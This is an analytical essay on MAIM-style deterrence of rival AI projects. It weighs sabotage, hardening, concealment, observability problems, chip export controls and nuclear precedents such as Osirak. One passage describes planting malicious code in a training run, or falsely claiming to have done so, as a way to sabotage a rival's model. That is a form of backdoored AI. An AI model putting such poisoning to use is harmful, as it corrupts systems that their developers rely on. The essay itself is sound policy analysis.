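After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, Iraq began a secret enrichment program led by a physicist Saddam had just released from prison. An AI developer that lost a data center to sabotage might likewise hide its work and try harder. No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to delay it, so arguments about how a developer would react rest on reasoning, the nuclear record, and the effects of milder measures such as American controls on chip exports.

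### Hiding and hardening

Supporters of MAIM think AI projects will stay exposed for some time. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The data centers that hold it are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Protecting the buildings, chip supply and company secrets would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind its competitors.

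Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt that this exposure will last. A developer can rebuild a data center or move its training runs to another. New methods let developers train one model across several sites, which makes each site less important. A government that wanted AI badly enough for military purposes could build underground from the start.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe today's commercial data centers, while Wildeford and Delaney have in mind what a worried government might build. Whether a developer chooses to harden its project depends on how much hardening would slow its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is three years from its goal and that hardening slows it by a fifth, so that it needs three years and nine months. If a successful attack would delay the project by two years, and hardening would prevent the attack, then hardening reduces the expected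 delay only if the chance of such an attack is above about 38% by the developer's estimate.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, gives reasons to think that defending an AI project against sabotage would be expensive. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he notes that a defender pays most of the cost up front and has a lot to protect, including chip plants, power lines, software and staff. If the defender leaves some of these exposed, the attacker can target those.

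In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also describes a kind of sabotage that physical barriers would not stop. An attacker could plant malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and the developer might then hesitate to use its own model for military purposes.

Mueller and the supporters of MAIM disagree about whether hardening an AI project would alarm a rival. Mueller thinks most protective measures would not, because they add little to a state's power to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a hidden and heavily hardened project to cause panic. Their argument is stronger if the rival fears the AI itself, because a bunker takes away the rival's chance to stop the project, even though the bunker threatens nobody.

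The same disagreement extends to where data centers should be built. The MAIM proposal would put them in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attack looks more likely to lead to a wider war. A government determined to protect its project would have reason to build near civilians.

### If covert sabotage stops working

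Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it would be especially dangerous if a developer were well defended against quiet sabotage but still exposed to missiles. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work.) They expect security at the leading projects to improve, partly because a developer could use many of its own AIs to find and fix flaws in its software. Better surveillance would also make it harder for saboteurs to enter the buildings. Rivals that wanted to stop such a project would then have to attack it openly.

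If a state can't use the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, it has to choose between doing nothing and risking a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that considers firing missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced model there. The government might make this mistake because the rival has begun to hide such work.

They note that the danger arises once some rivals can no longer get in, or can get in but cannot do enough damage, even if defenses are imperfect. Weaker states would probably lose access first. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of either disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models.

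By 2021 Israel's sabotage of Iran's nuclear program was yielding less and less, and in 2025 Israel turned to bombing. Other events also contributed to that decision, but the declining returns from sabotage did not persuade Israel to accept the program.

### What rivals can see

MAIM requires states to know when a rival's project has become dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they would.

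Chips and data centers are the easiest things to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Progress can also come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it. The work is spread over many companies and sites, with at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying is also provocative, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

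A state could misjudge a rival's AI project in either direction. Arnold describes a scenario in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence and attacks. In the opposite case, American agencies miss an important new model design and do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems would exist in any race to superintelligence, even without MAIM. That is largely true, since competitors would keep secrets and governments would worry about each other's AI anyway. But the threat of sabotage would give AI companies a reason to hide progress that they now advertise to attract customers, investors and staff. A company that expected an attack on whoever came closest to superintelligence would want to seem further behind. Arnold expects states to spread false information for this purpose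 and considers it rational, because a state would do whatever it could to avoid sabotage.

Successful concealment would also make false alarms more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in twenty of a rival's large computing projects is a real bid for superintelligence. If an agency raises the alarm over 80% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects, about 30% of its alarms will be correct. If the rival then hides its work better, so that the agency raises the alarm over only 40% of the real bids and 20% of the harmless projects, fewer than 10% of its alarms will be correct, and it will miss 60% of the real bids.

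Sarah Kreps, who had earlier studied attacks on nuclear facilities with Fuhrmann, considers uncertainty of this kind the main danger. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate in the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else can do. She prefers fast progress that others can follow through published test results and disclosures about models and compute use. A developer trying to avoid sabotage would have reason to withhold this information. If Kreps is right, sabotage that slowed AI and made it more secret would prolong the most dangerous period.

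Miles Brundage's chapter in the same collection points to a weakness in her remedy. Brundage thinks fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, so faster progress would bring its own dangers even if everybody could watch it.

MAIM's supporters want states to agree on ways of checking each other, including inspections of data centers, and hope that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not agree to a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. But after an actual attack, a government might refuse inspections for the reason Iran gives, that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets.

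Inspection would be intrusive in any case, because from the outside a data center serving customers looks much like one running the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, argue that military and civilian AI are so intertwined that checking one would expose secrets about the other.

### Whether a threatened state would stop

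The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that a threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting would have essentially the same result for a state as being attacked, "loss of the program." A state that expects to lose its project either way may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

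A simple calculation shows how much depends on this equivalence. Let *V* be what a state would gain by finishing, *s* the chance that rivals stop it, *C* the harm an attack would do beyond ending the project, and *H* what the state would have if it stopped voluntarily. Leaving aside the cost of the work itself, it continues if

(1 − *s*) × *V* − *s* × *C* > *H*.

With *V* set at 100, and the other values invented, the results are as follows:

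| Value of stopping (*H*) | Further harm from an attack (*C*) | The state continues if the chance of being stopped is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 60% |
| 40 | 100 | 30% |

The RAND argument corresponds to the top row, where only certain failure would deter a state. It probably overstates what a state would lose by stopping. MAIM's supporters want to tie the threat of attack to especially dangerous practices, such as an intelligence recursion. A state would lose its chance of dominance whether it gave up these practices or was attacked. But if it gave them up, it would keep its data centers, researchers and commercial AI, some of which an attack would destroy.

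A country also gains more from stopping if its rival stops too. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. If China attacked while racing ahead, the United States would be more likely to escalate. In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

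Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can be useful even if the rival continues its project, because it can push the rival toward safer methods and makes it spend on protection what it would otherwise spend on research. They also argue that if a state hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, others will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. This last claim is weak because frightened states also harden their facilities, as Iran's tunnels illustrate, so rivals that treat hardening as proof of aggression will often be wrong.

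Mazarr also warns that the threat of attack gives a state close to superintelligence a reason to hurry, because it could prevent the attack once it had superintelligence.

An attack might also convince people who had doubted that superintelligence mattered. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If the United States risked war to stop a Chinese project, these skeptics would have strong evidence that the US government took the possibility seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a state that races can persuade its rival that it has to race too, and so create the competitor it feared.

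Domestic politics could push the United States either to back down or to continue. Delaney expects American voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, but warns that leaders may be unwilling to look weak by giving in. He puts the chance that the United States would back down under attack at about 60%. He also estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect American superintelligence to disempower it, and a 60% chance that it then acts forcefully enough to delay American AI by six months. MAIM works as its supporters predict only if all three happen. Multiplying the estimates puts the chance of that at about 25%, though each one is a guess.

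A state that is behind may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, and then to copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would interrupt research that China was hoping to copy.

James Fearon's chapter in the collection questions the fear behind the whole dispute, arguing that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons or intercept them all. Such an operation has thousands of steps that nobody can test beforehand, and the defender can add decoys, act at random or deliver its weapons by other means. A nuclear power that lost the AI race could therefore still protect itself from conquest. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to sabotage a rival's project, and the rival would have less reason to risk everything to finish it. But Mueller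 points out that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

### Resilience without threats

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless than threaten them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win or slow the race. It is modeled on how the United States and the Soviet Union came to live with each other's nuclear weapons.

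Mazarr proposes something similar and adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI. The essay approvingly quotes a ChatGPT summary, according to which strategies based on threats risk "encouraging secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability." Yet Mazarr's protective measures include hiding parts of the AI industry. A country that followed this advice would become harder to observe even if no one sabotaged it.

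A project can be resilient without being secret. Ten visible data centers that can take over one another's work may survive as well as three hidden ones, and they are less likely to set off a false alarm. Spare capacity therefore eases Kreps's problem, while concealment makes it worse. A strategy like Rideout would be safer if it relied mainly on spare capacity, although that costs more than concealment when chips are scarce.

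Mueller admits that no strategy can achieve every goal at once. A state cannot fully protect its project while leaving it exposed to reassure a rival, because openness that calms suspicion also helps an attacker.

### What chip export controls suggest

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the nearest thing to an observed case of sabotage against an AI project, because they deny a rival compute it would otherwise have had. But they destroy nothing and kill nobody, and they mostly limit what American companies and their partners may sell, so a government is likely to resent them less than an explosion.

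American export controls on chips appear to have slowed Chinese developers. In late 2025 Astral Codex Ten estimated that America had a tenfold lead in compute, which is partly due to the controls and partly to much greater American spending. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

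The controls also helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips because Chinese officials had encouraged it to, and in September 2025 Huawei announced plans for new AI chips every year through 2028. It is hard to tell how much the controls added to China's effort to make its own chips, just as it is hard to tell what effect the Osirak raid had. China was already trying to depend less on foreign chips under its Made in China 2025 plan, which dates from 2015.

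Scarcity may also have encouraged better methods. AI Frontiers reports that R1 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and that its makers partly credited advances in algorithms. A chip shortage gives a company a strong reason to economize, but any company that pays for its own computing has the same reason, so scarcity may not explain the lower cost.

Export controls on chips have not made Chinese labs noticeably more secretive about their models. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to download, which gives outsiders a good view of what the models can do. But the controls have led to smuggling, which hides part of the chip supply.

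The controls have not provoked an all-out race either. In October 2026, four years after they began, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports indicate that Chinese experts do not see a moment of grave disadvantage approaching. A country can thus be denied important technology for years without reacting as Iraq did after the raid. The controls are weaker evidence about sabotage, because China could adapt to them gradually and without public humiliation. Syria, whose leader had also been able to avoid admitting a loss, did not react like Iraq either.

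### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program, rather than to the threat of nuclear retaliation. The comparison is useful, but AI projects differ from the programs that states have bombed in ways that affect whether sabotage would make them more secret and more determined.

Companies own most AI projects. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and that researchers still moved between laboratories and countries. But Delaney expects the US government to become more involved in AI if China starts sabotaging projects in the United States. A government in charge could classify the research, restrict foreign staff and stop publication, which would be the closest parallel to the office that Saddam created for Jafar. Private ownership could also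 help the attacker, since investors may withdraw from a company that foreign states are attacking, and the government cannot order them to stay.

AI work is also easier to hide. Iraq had to conceal factories, whereas an AI developer can leave its data centers in plain view and hide what they are running. The developer can restore its models from copies, so it needs less extra effort than Iraq did to recover, and satellites would reveal less about whether it had recovered.

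The likely targets, China and the United States, already have nuclear weapons. Saddam could conclude from the 1981 raid that only a bomb would protect Iraq from the next one, but an attack on a data center would not convince China or the United States that they were defenseless. They could also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attacker would therefore be drawn to small, deniable operations, which Mueller points out are also likely to achieve less. If the victim identified the attacker anyway, the attacker would have provoked it for only a short delay.

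Finally, leading AI projects have less room to accelerate than Iraq's nuclear program did. By the earlier break-even formula, a project with two years left that loses one year's progress has to work 1.5 times as fast to finish on its original date. Iraq's program was small, so the government could multiply its staff and budget. The big American technology companies already spend enormous sums on compute and have to wait for parts, so even a government with unlimited money would struggle to speed them up by half. If China is not yet racing, its projects seem to have more room to accelerate, and attacking them would carry a greater risk of backfiring than attacking American ones.

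Even a project that is already working as fast as it can could save time by taking less care. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage found that outside testers now get from a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Cutting the remaining testing would therefore save only weeks. A developer could gain more time by moving researchers and chips from safety work to making its models more capable, but that would increase the risk of losing control of the AI, which is one of the dangers that sabotage is supposed to prevent.
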